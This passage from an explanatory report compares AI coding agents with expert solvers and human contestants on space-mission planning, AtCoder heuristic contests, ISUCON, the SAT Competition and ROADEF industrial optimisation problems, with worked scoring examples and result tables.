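SpOC would suit such a test well. ESA's *SpOC 4* (2026) describes three problems about supplying tomatoes to the Moon, open from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Entrants assign deliveries from Earth orbits to lunar destinations, plan the quickest route for collecting tomatoes stranded in lunar orbit, and spell out an advertisement in Morse code using as few spacecraft as possible. Planning the collection route resembles ordering the asteroids in GTOC 12, since the difficulty of each hop depends on where the targets are in their orbits at the time. According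 to ESA's *SpOC4* code repository, entrants will get Python validation code and example solutions. The leaderboard stays open after the deadline, so researchers could still enter an agent.

GECCO (2026) lists two accepted entries for SpOC, both from the same four researchers. Their titles mention permutation encodings and simulated annealing, which are conventional optimisation methods. Entries in other GECCO competitions do name coding agents or language models, mostly for designing algorithms and routing vehicles. Titles don't show who wrote the code, so some SpOC entrants may have had help from an agent without saying so.

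The nearest evidence about newer agents comes from tests that contain some part of the GTOC task.

### Scheduling satellites

*AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) tested six models on five kinds of space planning, with Claude Code as the harness. The agents had up to two hours per case to make decisions such as which satellite should photograph which city and when to send the pictures down. Each plan covered four days. The satellites' orbits were given, and a supplied physics program worked out what each satellite could see, so the agents never had to plan months of steering for a spacecraft with a weak engine.

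One of the five tasks is to divide antenna time on NASA's Deep Space Network among missions that together request more hours than are available. If a mission requests 10 hours and gets 6, its unsatisfied share *U* is 0.4. The score is the root mean square of *U* across missions, √(mean of *U*²), and lower is better. Squaring makes uneven allocations score worse. If three missions each miss a third of their time, the score is 0.33, but if two get everything and the third gets nothing, it rises to 0.58.

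The agents scored between 0.53 and 0.59, where lower is better, and their schedules gave at least one mission no time. Simple greedy rules scored 0.87 to 0.89, a trained reinforcement-learning program 0.32 and an integer-programming solver 0.30. Wang and colleagues concluded that agents substantially underperformed specialised solvers, though the integer-programming solver took about 20 hours.

That verdict was out of date within the year. A later version of the benchmark, renamed AstroAgentBench, covers seven families of tasks and tests newer agents, including Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The best agents now match or beat the reference solvers on several families, though the reference solutions are not proven optimal and each family has only five test cases. Weak runs remain common. Of 175 runs, 12.6 per cent ended with an invalid plan and another 9.1 per cent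 with a valid plan that scored zero.

Records of individual runs show an agent making the kind of repair that Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly failed to make in GTOC 12. In a task that asks for a new constellation of satellites, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own orbit calculation, and the official checker rejected the plan because a camera pointed 30.041 degrees from the vertical, over the limit of 30. The agent traced the discrepancy to the way it calculated orbits and rotated coordinates, corrected both and got the plan accepted. In a task about relay satellites, an agent first saved an empty but valid plan, then improved it until it met every communication request.

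Agents did not always use the official checker available to them. Claude Opus 4.6 did not call it in any of its five cases of photographing whole regions. In a stereo-imaging run, an agent wrote its own checker, which found no problems, but the official checker rejected the plan and the run scored zero.

### Calculating one trajectory

*HELIOS* (Huang, 2026), published in July, addresses how best to use a weak engine on a given route, a part of GTOC that satellite scheduling leaves out. TheAntipodes did this with a direct method, in which the computer chooses the thrust for each short stretch of the flight. *HELIOS* uses an indirect method, which pairs each of the ship's seven state variables (three for position, three for velocity and one for mass) with a costate that measures how much a small change in that variable would affect the final fuel use.

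A theorem called Pontryagin's minimum principle then gives the thrust from the costates. For a minimum-fuel flight, the engine should run either at full power or not at all, and the costates determine when it switches on or off and where it points. The flight therefore depends on the costates' starting values. The program guesses these values, simulates the flight, measures how far it misses the target and corrects the guess. A simple rendezvous has eight unknowns: the starting values of the seven costates and a scaling factor. Each stop along the way adds more.

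Specialists normally derive a new set of equations for each type of mission, and HELIOS gives this work to a language model. The model reads a description in ordinary language, derives the equations and writes part of a C++ program. A fixed template supplies the numerical solver and usually the equations of motion, and the model's instructions include rules about common mistakes. If the program does not compile, the model gets up to three attempts to fix it without changing the mathematics. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these repairs raised the number of programs that compiled from 4 to all 11, but only 4 of the 11 found a trajectory.

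Huang tested eight open-weight models on 11 missions from published papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first with 905 points out of 1,100. However, a model can earn 70 of the 100 points for each mission by reading the problem, deriving the equations and producing code that compiles, even if the program never finds a trajectory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs converged on a solution in four missions. Qwen3.7-Max came second with 886 points, but its programs converged in six missions, the most of any model. Huang acknowledges that luck also affected convergence, because the solver started from random guesses.

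The hardest mission, with 48 unknowns, flies from one asteroid to another with 30-day stops at three more on the way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program solved it at the first guess and reached the last asteroid with a position error of 73 metres, against the 1,000 km that GTOC 12 allows. But the asteroids and their order were given. A GTOC team must choose its own sequence from thousands of asteroids, repeat the process for a whole fleet and pass an independent validator, none of which HELIOS attempts.

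### Flying rockets in a game

Agents have gone furthest in Kerbal Space Program, a computer game about building rockets and flying them around a scaled-down solar system. Vals AI's *Time Horizon Index* (2026) sets 30 missions in a fixed order, starting with a landing on the game's moon, and gives the agent 120 hours for all of them. The agent writes a file that describes the rocket and a Python program that flies it. A separate process, which the agent cannot alter, records and scores each flight. A completed mission earns one point, and reaching a stage such as orbit or landing earns a fraction of a point.

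On 7 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 91.33 per cent, or 27.4 missions. GPT-6 Astra had 90.50 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 had 63.33 per cent. Opus 5.5's predecessor, Claude Opus 5, had reached 18.83 per cent with the same harness. Each model ran one campaign, so the quarter-mission gap between the top two means little, but the rise from under 6 missions for Opus 5 to more than 27 for Opus 5.5 is hard to put down to chance.

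Vals AI estimates that an expert player would need 90 to 120 hours for the first 28 missions. Nobody has played that exact sequence, so Vals AI started from the record of a 50-hour marathon and a player survey, and added landing times to both.

These missions require much of the practical skill that the GTOC 12 agents lacked. The program has to work, the units have to be consistent, and the rocket needs enough fuel to return. The agent can test its craft before a scored flight and carry its files and notes from one mission to the next. Unlike GTOC, the index awards points for completion, so an inefficient rocket earns the same point as an efficient one. The organisers also choose the destinations.

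The last mission, a grand tour by a single astronaut, is most like a GTOC problem because the order of visits matters. Claude Opus 5.5 earned nothing for it because the missions have to be done in order, and its campaign ended while it was still trying to bring an astronaut back from Eve, two missions earlier. Its ability to plan such a tour therefore remains untested.

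## How have agents done in live contests against people?

In July 2025, an OpenAI system came second in the world final of AtCoder's heuristic contests, and a year later OpenAI won by a wide margin. In both finals, the AI system and the human finalists worked on the same new problem over the same period, whereas the GTOC 12 agents had worked on an old problem without live opponents.

### What a good AtCoder program does

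Entrants in an AtCoder Heuristic Contest see their program's score on hidden instances and keep submitting better versions until time runs out. In a four-hour contest that score is usually final, but longer contests score programs on new instances at the end.

In ahc006, the food-delivery contest described earlier, the program had two seconds to choose its 50 orders and plan a route. The map is a square, 800 units on each side. The courier starts and finishes at an office in the centre and can carry any number of meals at once. Distance is the east-west gap plus the north-south gap, so a restaurant 100 units east and 50 units north of the office is 150 units away.

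A simple program could pick the orders closest to the office, then quickly build a route and improve it with small changes, as in the delivery round with 200 customers. Here it can swap one order for another as well as move stops. Soon, though, no single change helps, even if a different set of orders would give a much shorter route.

*Simulated annealing* gets around this by sometimes accepting a change for the worse. If a change adds Δ units to the route, the program accepts it with probability

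e^(−Δ/τ)

where τ, the temperature, falls as time runs out. At a temperature of 100, a change that adds 50 units has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance. At a temperature of 5, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. The program therefore wanders widely at first and settles down later.

Speed matters because a program that tests a change in one microsecond rather than ten can try two million changes in two seconds rather than 200,000. Imajuku and colleagues say the standard approaches to many kinds of contest problem are well known, but implementation details can still change the result dramatically. This favours anyone who can write and test many variants quickly.

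### What the reruns found in June 2025

ALE-Bench, built with AtCoder's help, reuses 40 problems from AtCoder contests up to April 2025. It scores an agent's submitted program on the hidden instances and calculates where the program would have ranked among the human entrants. It then converts the rank into AtCoder's performance value, which makes results on different problems comparable.

In the simplest test, Imajuku and colleagues asked 22 models for a program and let them correct it only if it failed to run or gave invalid answers. OpenAI's o3, at its high reasoning setting, was the only one to average more than 1,000. The human average was 1,260. The researchers also let some of the models revise their programs for four hours, with a practice score after each attempt, and this made a large difference:

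| Model | One answer | Four hours | Four hours, short contests | Four hours, long contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1,520 | 1,677 | 1,307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1,352 | 1,389 | 1,301 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1,217 | 1,293 | 1,114 |

o4-mini-high ranked in the top 22.3 per cent of human users by average performance, but in the top 11.8 per cent by AtCoder's rating formula, which rewards occasional high scores. People with a similar rating are much more consistent, reaching a performance of 1,600 in about 56 per cent of their contests, while o4-mini-high reached it in 13 of the 40 problems, or 32.5 per cent. The model achieved very high scores about as often as these people did.

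All three models did worse on problems from long contests. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that in short contests a model can outdo people by writing many more programs. In four hours o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 and their own ALE-Agent wrote about 1,000, while a person may have time for only a few approaches. It was harder to match the more sophisticated programs that people develop over a week or two. But the models had four hours for every problem, even those on which people had had 199 to 367 hours, and this must account for some of the gap on long contests.

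ALE-Agent shows the same pattern. Its instructions include expert advice on techniques such as simulated annealing and beam search, and it develops several versions of each promising program at once. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten selected problems, the advice alone raised average performance only from 1,167 to 1,264, so most of the rise to ALE-Agent's 1,879 came from developing several versions at once. ALE-Agent averaged 2,285 on the five problems from short contests but only 1,474 on the five from long contests.

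### Second place in Tokyo

The 2025 heuristic final lasted ten hours. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, OpenAI's system worked on its own under the same rules as the human finalists. It started strongly, lost the lead, caught up and was overtaken near the end by Przemysław Dębiak. Dębiak is a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and used to work at OpenAI.

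GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI, a margin of about 9.5 per cent. This percentage is a poor measure of how much better Dębiak's program was, because each contest has its own scoring formula. A lead of 9.5 per cent may be enormous on one problem but small enough to close in an hour on another.

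OpenAI, which also sponsored the event, did not reveal which model it used. heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes the model as specially adapted. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it used either, so it's hard to say why the system did so much better than anything in ALE-Bench a month earlier. The model may have been stronger, the system may have had far more computing power, or the problem may have suited it.

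### First place in a four-hour contest

On 14 December 2025, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won AHC058, a regular four-hour AtCoder contest with 804 participants. Sakana AI calls this the first known win by an AI agent in a major optimisation programming contest held in real time. ALE-Agent had been entering AtCoder's contests with special permission, under the name fishylene.

The problem was about machines that produce apples and machines that build those machines. A program had to plan 500 steps, deciding which machines to upgrade and in what order. In a simplified version, suppose a basic machine makes one apple per step, and a builder makes one basic machine per step, which starts work on the next step. With *n* steps left, a basic machine yields *n* apples, while a builder yields *n*(*n* − 1)/2:

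| Steps left | Apples from a basic machine | Apples from a builder |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 124,750 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

A good plan therefore invests in builders early and switches to basic machines near the end. The real problem also had several product lines, and entrants had to choose which to invest in. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, regards this choice as the core of the problem. Annealing that changes one step at a time tends to get stuck, because a plan halfway between two good investment strategies is usually poor.

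AtCoder's problem-setters expected entrants to compare many overall strategies roughly and then refine the promising ones. ALE-Agent instead built a starting plan with a greedy method, which takes the best-looking purchase at each step. This method can easily undervalue a builder that is not yet producing anything, so ALE-Agent's program gave idle machines a "virtual power", as if they were already useful. During the annealing stage, the program could make small changes to the plan or rebuild large parts of it at once. It also used precomputed tables and a fast simulation to fit more attempts into the time limit.

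Sakana AI describes this as a novel algorithm that outperformed the intended solution. Iwata, on the same page, is a little more reserved, noting that the runner-up, a human contestant called yosupo, had also escaped poor plans by changing large parts of them at once. Iwata thinks ALE-Agent's advantage probably came from the variety of greedy methods it used to rebuild them. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because it seemed to need insight from experiments. Nochide still thinks people handled the greedy part better, but was impressed by the agent's annealing method and by how many variants it had tried.

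ALE-Agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then went straight to the top of the provisional ranking. It traded the lead with yosupo for a while and stayed ahead from about two and a half hours in. Sakana AI's account does not give the final margin in points, but it lists 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or about 20 a minute over the four hours. The total cost was about $1,300, including about $1,000 in model fees, or about 13 times as much per problem as in the June study.

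ALE-Agent's earlier entries had often ranked highly without winning. Its results over the whole series gave it a virtual rating of 2,592, which would have placed it 66th among active users. This rating is a better guide to its general level at the time than its first-place finish, although it includes results from earlier versions.

### OpenAI's win in July 2026

OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors" at the next world final, in Psyho's words. The format should have suited people better, because the final ran over two days and the organisers chose a problem designed to help humans, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports. AtCoder offered a bonus of 600,000 yen, called the Humanity Prevails Award, to any finalist who beat the AI and took first place, but nobody won it. The organisers handed out "humanity surrenders"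 awards at the ceremony instead.

Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. A margin given in working time is easier to interpret than the previous year's 9.5 per cent, but this one is a single expert's guess.

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* required five minutes between submissions and accepted none between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second. The wait stops an agent from flooding the official validator, but the agent can still test programs on its own instances. A ban on overnight submissions alone doesn't stop a program from computing, so the break may have given OpenAI's system ten more working hours while the finalists slept.

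More is known about the system OpenAI entered the next day in the finals' other division, where problems have exact solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Borys Minaiev as saying that it consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness for using more computing power during the contest. The system had no internet access and solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that no human finalist solved. The heuristic entry may have been similar, but Minaiev was describing the exact-solution entry. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed the cost or computing power of either entry.

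### ISUCON 2026: everyone brings an agent

ISUCON, the Japanese contest in speeding up a web service, put no limits on AI in 2026. The organisers had considered banning or restricting it, but concluded that a ban was unenforceable and that the fastest team should win by whatever means. Many people had told them that agents could beat the winning scores of past editions very quickly. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026), a member of the problem-setting team, says the team worried that the result would depend mainly on how much each entrant spent on agents.

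The organisers therefore designed a problem that could not be solved from the source code alone. The service, ISUReal, is a photo-sharing network with users in Asia, Europe and America, who must post a photo before they can see their friends' photos. Every message between regions takes an extra 100 milliseconds, and the connection carries at most 200 megabits a second. Teams must study the server logs to work out how the service blocks abusive users. The organisers left out a traditional ISUCON fault, in which a program sends the database many small queries instead of one large one. Agents now fix this fault at once, and the delay between regions would have made it ruin the starting score.

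An official program plays the part of the users for about a minute and counts the actions that succeed:

score = sum of (successful actions × points per action × regional factor)

The factor is 1 for Asia and 1.5 for Europe and America. The minute represents five days and a final event. A user who reaches the photos within 0.25 seconds invites two people, one who takes a second invites 1.5 on average, and one who takes two seconds or more invites nobody. New users can then earn points and invite others, but if more than 1 per cent of requests fail, nobody new joins the next day. A small improvement in speed can therefore raise the score a great deal, and so can a repair that seems unrelated to speed.

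Of the 856 teams that registered, 662 completed at least one test run during the eight hours. Agents evidently wrote some of the questions to the organisers. These questions quoted the rules by section, gave times in Japanese and universal time, and promised to do nothing until permission arrived. One team sent three of them in about eight minutes.

The winner, kawasy, a former chief technology officer of the Japanese company Wantedly, let Claude Code run for the full eight hours without intervening. laiso (2026), in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, summarises kawasy's published account and argues that the preparation deserves as much attention as the contest itself. Over more than three months, kawasy tried different tools on past ISUCON problems, wrote new practice problems and designed the cycle of testing and revision. The final harness was fairly simple. It ran standard Claude Code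 inside kawasy's own loop, which supplied instructions, tracked the stages of work and called on other agents to audit it. kawasy also prepared a tool to decide when to stop, which calculated an expected value from past scores and the time left, and ended the work after a run that passed a threshold.

In the winning design, the service no longer used its database. Each server kept current data in memory, and one server put all changes in order and passed them to the others, so that every copy stayed the same. Old data sat in a file that the program could read directly. laiso considers these fairly classic techniques.

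The runner-up, ichyo, gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, a prepared set of instructions and then mostly watched (*ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記*, 2026). One agent read the original program and wrote about 1,000 lines describing what it did. Another designed a new program from this description without seeing the code, so that the original's deliberately inefficient design would not influence it.

The rewrite did not raise the score at first. At 11:35 a team that had been improving the original program step by step had 35,263 points, while ichyo's last valid score was 3,628. ichyo's first test of the new program, at 12:04, failed because the program showed users posts they should not have seen. Large images had clogged the connection between regions, and a server that had fallen behind was sending out old data. By 12:27 the agent had fixed this and the score was 92,537. An hour later it was 285,574,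 and the final score was 475,546.

ichyo contributed occasional questions, such as why one of the two Asian servers was idle. At that point the other Asian server was working at full capacity and the remaining three were doing almost nothing. Some of these questions led to the next improvement, so the second place can't be credited to the agent alone.

The team that had been ahead at 11:35 finished with about 127,000 points. ikura-hamu (2026) explains in *ISUCON 2026 リアクティブ二子玉川～♪ ブログ #ISUCON* that agents often keep making small improvements and miss a much larger one. To counter this, the team's three members each ran their own agents and borrowed the best changes from one another. They did not move the service's working data into memory until about 14:35, two hours after ichyo's new program had passed its first test. Another team, a pair who neither read nor wrote code during the contest,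 came 36th with 211,213 points. pirosiki (2026) recalls in *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした* that the pair had planned to keep everything in memory but decided to read from the database because some changes had to appear in every region.

All four teams relied on agents to write the code, yet the runner-up scored nearly four times as much as ikura-hamu's team. The early choice of design probably explains a good part of the gap, but the models and harnesses also differed, so we can't tell from the accounts how much. We also can't tell how a strong team without AI would have done on this problem.

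### A prize for beating the best solver made without AI

The SAT Competition compares programs that solve logical formulas. Each formula has variables that can be true or false, and the solver must find values that make the formula true or show that none exist. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs and software. According to SAT Competition, the score is the average running time, where an unsolved formula counts as twice the time limit. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, a solver that takes 100 seconds on one formula and 300 on another, and fails on a third, scores (100 + 300 + 2,000) / 3 = 800. Lower scores are better, and a single failure can outweigh many small gains in speed.

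In 2026 the organisers of the SAT competition added an AI track, in which an AI-tuned solver could win a prize only if it also beat the best solver made without AI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026) that a team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the group for satisfiable formulas in the parallel AI track. Their system proposed changes to a solver's code, tested them on a computer cluster, discarded those that did not help and recorded which ones worked on which kinds of formula.

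This condition sets a clearer standard than ranking AI systems only against each other, because the best of several weak entries would win nothing. However, the article is written from the winners' side and gives neither the margin nor the computing power. People had also put expert knowledge into the system, which it used. The prize is evidence that specialists with an AI pipeline can improve on the best conventional solver, a weaker result than an agent doing so without help.

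Under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, each team in the main track must also submit 20 formulas that have not appeared before, at least 10 of them neither too easy nor too hard. Nobody can then tune a solver to the whole test set in advance, although each team knows its own formulas.

### What the live setting controls

The main advantage of a live contest is that the problem is new, so nobody has published a solution when it starts. With old problems, researchers have to look for signs of contamination afterwards. For ALE-Bench, Imajuku and colleagues compared each model's results on contests from before and after the end of its training data, and saw no notable change. An AtCoder organiser also read the 12 programs that reached a performance of 2,000 in the four-hour tests and found none that closely resembled a known human entry. These checks are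 reassuring, but they could miss a model that picked up a useful idea from a discussion of the contest without copying any code.

A live entrant also gets only one chance, so its developers can't report the best of ten runs, and the organisers calculate the score. People compete at full effort for prizes, and everyone can follow the leaderboard. Some contestants can guess a rival's approach from the rival's score. ALE-Bench has no live leaderboard, which puts agents tested on it at a slight disadvantage.

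But one chance on one problem is a small sample, and developers can choose which contests to enter and which results to publicise. Sakana AI published ALE-Agent's whole record, so readers can see its lower placings as well as its win. Agents and people also still differ in computing power and preparation. Organisers may not be able to confirm that nobody helped an agent, especially when it runs on the entrant's own machines.

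Live results are also a poor measure of progress, because the problem changes every time. OpenAI went from second to first between the two world finals, but the second final was longer and had a different problem, which the organisers chose with AI in mind. To find out how much the system itself had improved, OpenAI would have to run the 2026 version on the 2025 problem, with the same ten hours and computing power.

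## Can agents match expert solvers on industrial problems?

Agents can usually improve a solver that experts have written, but on most industrial problems they have not yet written one as good themselves. This is the main result of a November 2026 study by Lv and colleagues, but the study barely covers the strongest models. In the same month, one of those models solved individual problems that commercial solvers had failed to solve for years.

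### Three industrial problems and two classical ones

The French operational research society ROADEF and its European counterpart EURO run the ROADEF/EURO Challenge. Lv and colleagues took the problems from its 2018, 2020 and 2022 editions.

In 2018 Saint-Gobain asked how to cut an order of rectangular pieces from large plates of glass. Every cut must run straight across the glass from edge to edge. The plates come in a fixed order, some have defects that no piece may contain, and pieces that belong to the same stack must come out in a set sequence. If a plan uses *K* plates of width *W* and height *H*, the objective is to minimise the lost area

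L = K × W × H − H × ρ − A

where *A* is the total area of the pieces and ρ is the width of the strip left over at the right of the last plate, which the factory can use later. Suppose the plates measure 6 m by 3 m, a plan uses three of them, the leftover strip is 2 m wide and the pieces add up to 45 m². The loss is 54 − 6 − 45 = 3 m². Lv and colleagues report it as a share of the glass consumed, here 3 / 48, or 6.25 per cent.

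The 2020 problem came from RTE, which operates the French electricity transmission grid. A solver chooses when to start each maintenance job, and every schedule carries a risk to the grid that depends on how the future turns out. For each period, the objective combines the mean risk μ across many scenarios with a high percentile *q* of the risk:

α × μ + (1 − α) × max(0, q − μ)

The score is the average of this over all periods. With α = 0.5, a schedule with a mean risk of 10 and a percentile of 16 scores 8, while one with a mean risk of 11 and a percentile of 12 scores 6. The second schedule is better despite its higher mean risk, because its risk in bad scenarios is lower.

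Renault's 2022 problem is to plan parts deliveries. A solver stacks the parts, assigns the stacks to trucks and places them on the truck floor, subject to delivery windows, unloading order and limits on the load on each axle. Filling trucks lowers transport costs, but parts that arrive early take up space at the plant, so the objective is the sum of transport and inventory costs.

The two classical problems are easier to state. In the travelling salesman problem, the solver finds the shortest round trip through a set of cities, as in the delivery round but without a deadline. In permutation flow-shop scheduling, jobs pass through a row of machines in the same order, and the solver chooses the order that finishes the last job earliest. A job starts on a machine once it has left the previous machine and the job ahead of it has left this one. For example, if job P needs one hour on the first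 machine and four on the second, and job Q needs four and then one, both jobs are done after six hours with P first, but after nine with Q first.

### How the study worked

Each agent had to improve an expert solver and, as a separate task, write a solver from scratch using only the problem description, the practice instances and the checking tools. On the ROADEF problems, it could make 50 full evaluations, each running one version of its program on every practice instance. For one of the tasks, the instructions required the agent to use all 50, even if progress levelled off. The researchers then froze the agent's chosen program and ran it on instances the agent had never seen.

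| Problem | Practice instances | Held-out instances | Time per held-out instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-shop scheduling | 60, with 100 or 200 jobs | 180, with 300–800 jobs | 6–48 minutes |
| Travelling salesman | 33, with 5,087–19,402 cities | 21, with 21,215–47,608 cities | 1 hour |
| Glass cutting | 15, with 68–656 pieces | 15, with 124–412 pieces | 1 hour |
| Grid maintenance | 15, with 89–706 jobs | 15, with 120–706 jobs | 15 minutes |
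| Truck loading | 50 | 105 | 15 or 25 minutes |

Only the two classical problems tested programs on instances much larger than the practice ones. The held-out instances for the industrial problems were new but broadly similar in size.

Three agents, running the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did both tasks on all five problems. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, only improved the two classical solvers. It did not work on the industrial problems or write a solver from scratch. It also ran at medium reasoning effort, while the others ran at high or maximum. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest model in the study, so the industrial results below come from somewhat weaker models.

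The researchers ran each finished program three or ten times per instance, but each agent wrote only one program per task, so small differences between agents could easily be luck.

### Where agents beat the expert program

The supplied solver for flow-shop scheduling uses iterated greedy, which removes a few jobs from the schedule, puts each one back where it adds the least time, and repeats. The table shows the average gap to the best-known schedules that came with the benchmark. A negative figure means the program's schedules were better on average.

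| Flow-shop scheduling | Improving the supplied solver | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.45% | −0.45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.53% | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 0.69% | −0.22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.08% | −0.46% |
| Supplied solver, unchanged | 2.05% | 2.05% |

The supplied solver's schedules are about 2% longer than the best known, and those from DeepSeek's own program are about 0.5% shorter. The programs written from scratch beat the benchmark's figure in 1,303 to 1,527 of their 1,800 runs, while the improved solvers beat it in at most five.

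All three agents that tried both tasks did better without the expert's code. Starting from that code seems to have held them back, even though they added new search methods to it. GPT-6 Astra's version, for instance, varied how many jobs to remove and searched more intensively near the end of the time limit.

The results for grid maintenance were largely similar. The supplied solver, which removes and rebuilds parts of the schedule, produced a valid schedule in only 24 of 45 held-out runs. The risk figures below are averages over the six instances on which the supplied solver and all the agents' programs succeeded every time.

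| Grid maintenance | Improved solver: mean risk | Valid runs (of 45) | From nothing: mean risk | Valid runs (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 16,959 | 38 | 17,888 | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | 16,981 | 27 | 16,696 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16,987 | 34 | 16,740 | 45 |
| Supplied solver, unchanged | 17,166 | 24 | 17,166 | 24 |

Kimi's and DeepSeek's own programs were more reliable than the expert solver and found schedules with about 2.5 per cent less risk. GLM's program was reliable, but its schedules were about 4 per cent worse. Kimi's program used about 43 hours of processor time in these tests, compared with 10 for the expert solver, which ran on a single thread, so some of Kimi's lead may come from using more computing power. DeepSeek's program used 11 hours and still outperformed the expert solver.

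### One changed parameter

The travelling salesman solver, EAX, was a harder target. It is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of tours and combines pairs of them, edge by edge, into shorter ones. The population is normally 300 tours, but Lv and colleagues also ran EAX with 100, changing nothing else.

| Travelling salesman | Improving EAX | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0144% | 0.73% |
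| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0203% | 0.40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0511% | 2.20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0734% | not tested |
| EAX with 300 tours | 2.2405% | 2.2405% |
| EAX with 100 tours | 0.0143% | 0.0143% |

A person could have matched Kimi's result by editing one number, although the agents' improvement looks large against the default setting. For a best-known tour of 1,000 km, the default solver's tour is about 22 km longer, Kimi's is 144 metres longer, and that of EAX with 100 tours is 143 metres longer. All four agents kept the central method of combining tours and changed other parts of the solver, including the population settings.

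The smaller population probably does better overall because the larger one runs out of time. EAX matched the best-known length in seven of 210 runs with 300 tours, compared with one run with 100 tours, so the larger population can do very well when it finishes.

On the practice instances, all four agents beat the 100-tour version, with gaps of 0.003 to 0.008 per cent compared with its 0.022 per cent, but none did on the larger held-out instances. GPT-6 Astra fell from first of the four in practice to last in the final test. Its changes evidently suited the sizes it had practised on, since two instances with more than 43,000 cities account for 79 per cent of its total gap.

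The programs that agents wrote from scratch always produced valid tours. The best of them beat EAX in its default setting by a wide margin, but its gap was 28 times that of the tuned EAX. If the researchers had tested EAX only in its default setting, they would have reported that an agent working from scratch had outperformed one of the best solvers for this problem.

### Glass and trucks

For glass cutting, the agents received a version of the solver that won the 2018 contest. The table gives the average share of glass wasted.

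| Glass cutting | Improving the champion | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 5.19% | 27.36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.30% | 23.45% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.32% | 18.71% |
| Champion, unchanged | 5.34% | 5.34% |

Kimi's version reduced waste on 13 of the 15 instances and tied on the other two. It saved only about 1.6 m² per 1,000 m² of glass used, but it started from the best entry in an international contest. GLM's small gain is doubtful because its solver exceeded the memory limit in 15 of 45 runs.

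Starting from scratch, the best agent wasted three and a half times as much glass as the champion. Every cutting plan was valid, so the agents had understood the rules. GLM's program used twice the champion's processor time, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain its weaker result. Kimi's program used only about 80 seconds of processor time per instance, although it had an hour on up to eight processors, and Lv and colleagues note that it often stopped early. The champion's method was published in 2021, so it may well have been in the models' training data, but they did not build anything comparable.

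The supplied solver for truck loading came from the team that finished sixth and was adapted to run on open-source software. Gaps are measured against the lowest cost any contest entry reached on each instance, and they cover the 83 instances on which every program always succeeded.

| Truck loading | Improved solver: gap | Valid runs (of 315) | From nothing: gap | Valid runs (of 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
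| Kimi K3 | −0.29% | 299 | 21.72% | 315 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.21% | 271 | 34.10% | 315 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.27% | 275 | 63.42% | 315 |
| Supplied solver, unchanged | 0.42% | 271 | 0.42% | 271 |

Kimi's improved solver beat the best contest results on average, which is the most impressive industrial result in the study. However, it used far more processor time than the original solver (about 52 hours against 8, according to records that may be incomplete), so the gain may come partly from more computation. The versions by GLM and DeepSeek failed on almost the same instances as the original, so they had kept its weaknesses. The programs written from scratch never failed, but their loading plans cost at least a fifth more than the best known.

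### Is it the problem or the opponent?

Lv and colleagues conclude that agents can design strong algorithms for problems with a fairly simple structure but struggle as the structure gets more complex. The results on glass and trucks fit this well. The results on the travelling salesman problem and grid maintenance fit less well. The travelling salesman problem is about as simple to state as flow-shop scheduling, and grid maintenance has many constraints, yet two of the three agents did well on it.

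Differences in the expert solvers' strength may explain just as much. EAX and the glass-cutting champion are among the best programs for their problems, whereas the flow-shop solver follows a deliberately simple method from 2007 and the grid solver failed in nearly half its runs. Starting from nothing, the agents beat only the two weaker solvers. Lv and colleagues caution that the flow-shop result applies to the programs they tested, not to every available solver. Separating the two explanations would require running the agents' flow-shop programs against today's best specialised solver.

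The study also tested whether agents do better than fixed workflows. With the same DeepSeek model, the OpenEvolve workflow did better than the agent on flow-shop scheduling, with a gap of 0.91 per cent against 1.08. The agent did better on the travelling salesman problem (0.020 per cent against 0.041) and on grid maintenance, where it found slightly less risky schedules. In glass cutting, OpenEvolve used all 50 evaluations and then submitted the original champion. A second workflow, ReEvo, could change only the one component the researchers had chosen, and it barely improved the flow-shop solver, reducing the gap from 2.05 to 1.94 per cent. Freedom to choose what to change appears to help, but each method had only one development attempt, so the smaller differences mean little.

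### Broader tests: Frontier-Eng and FrontierOR

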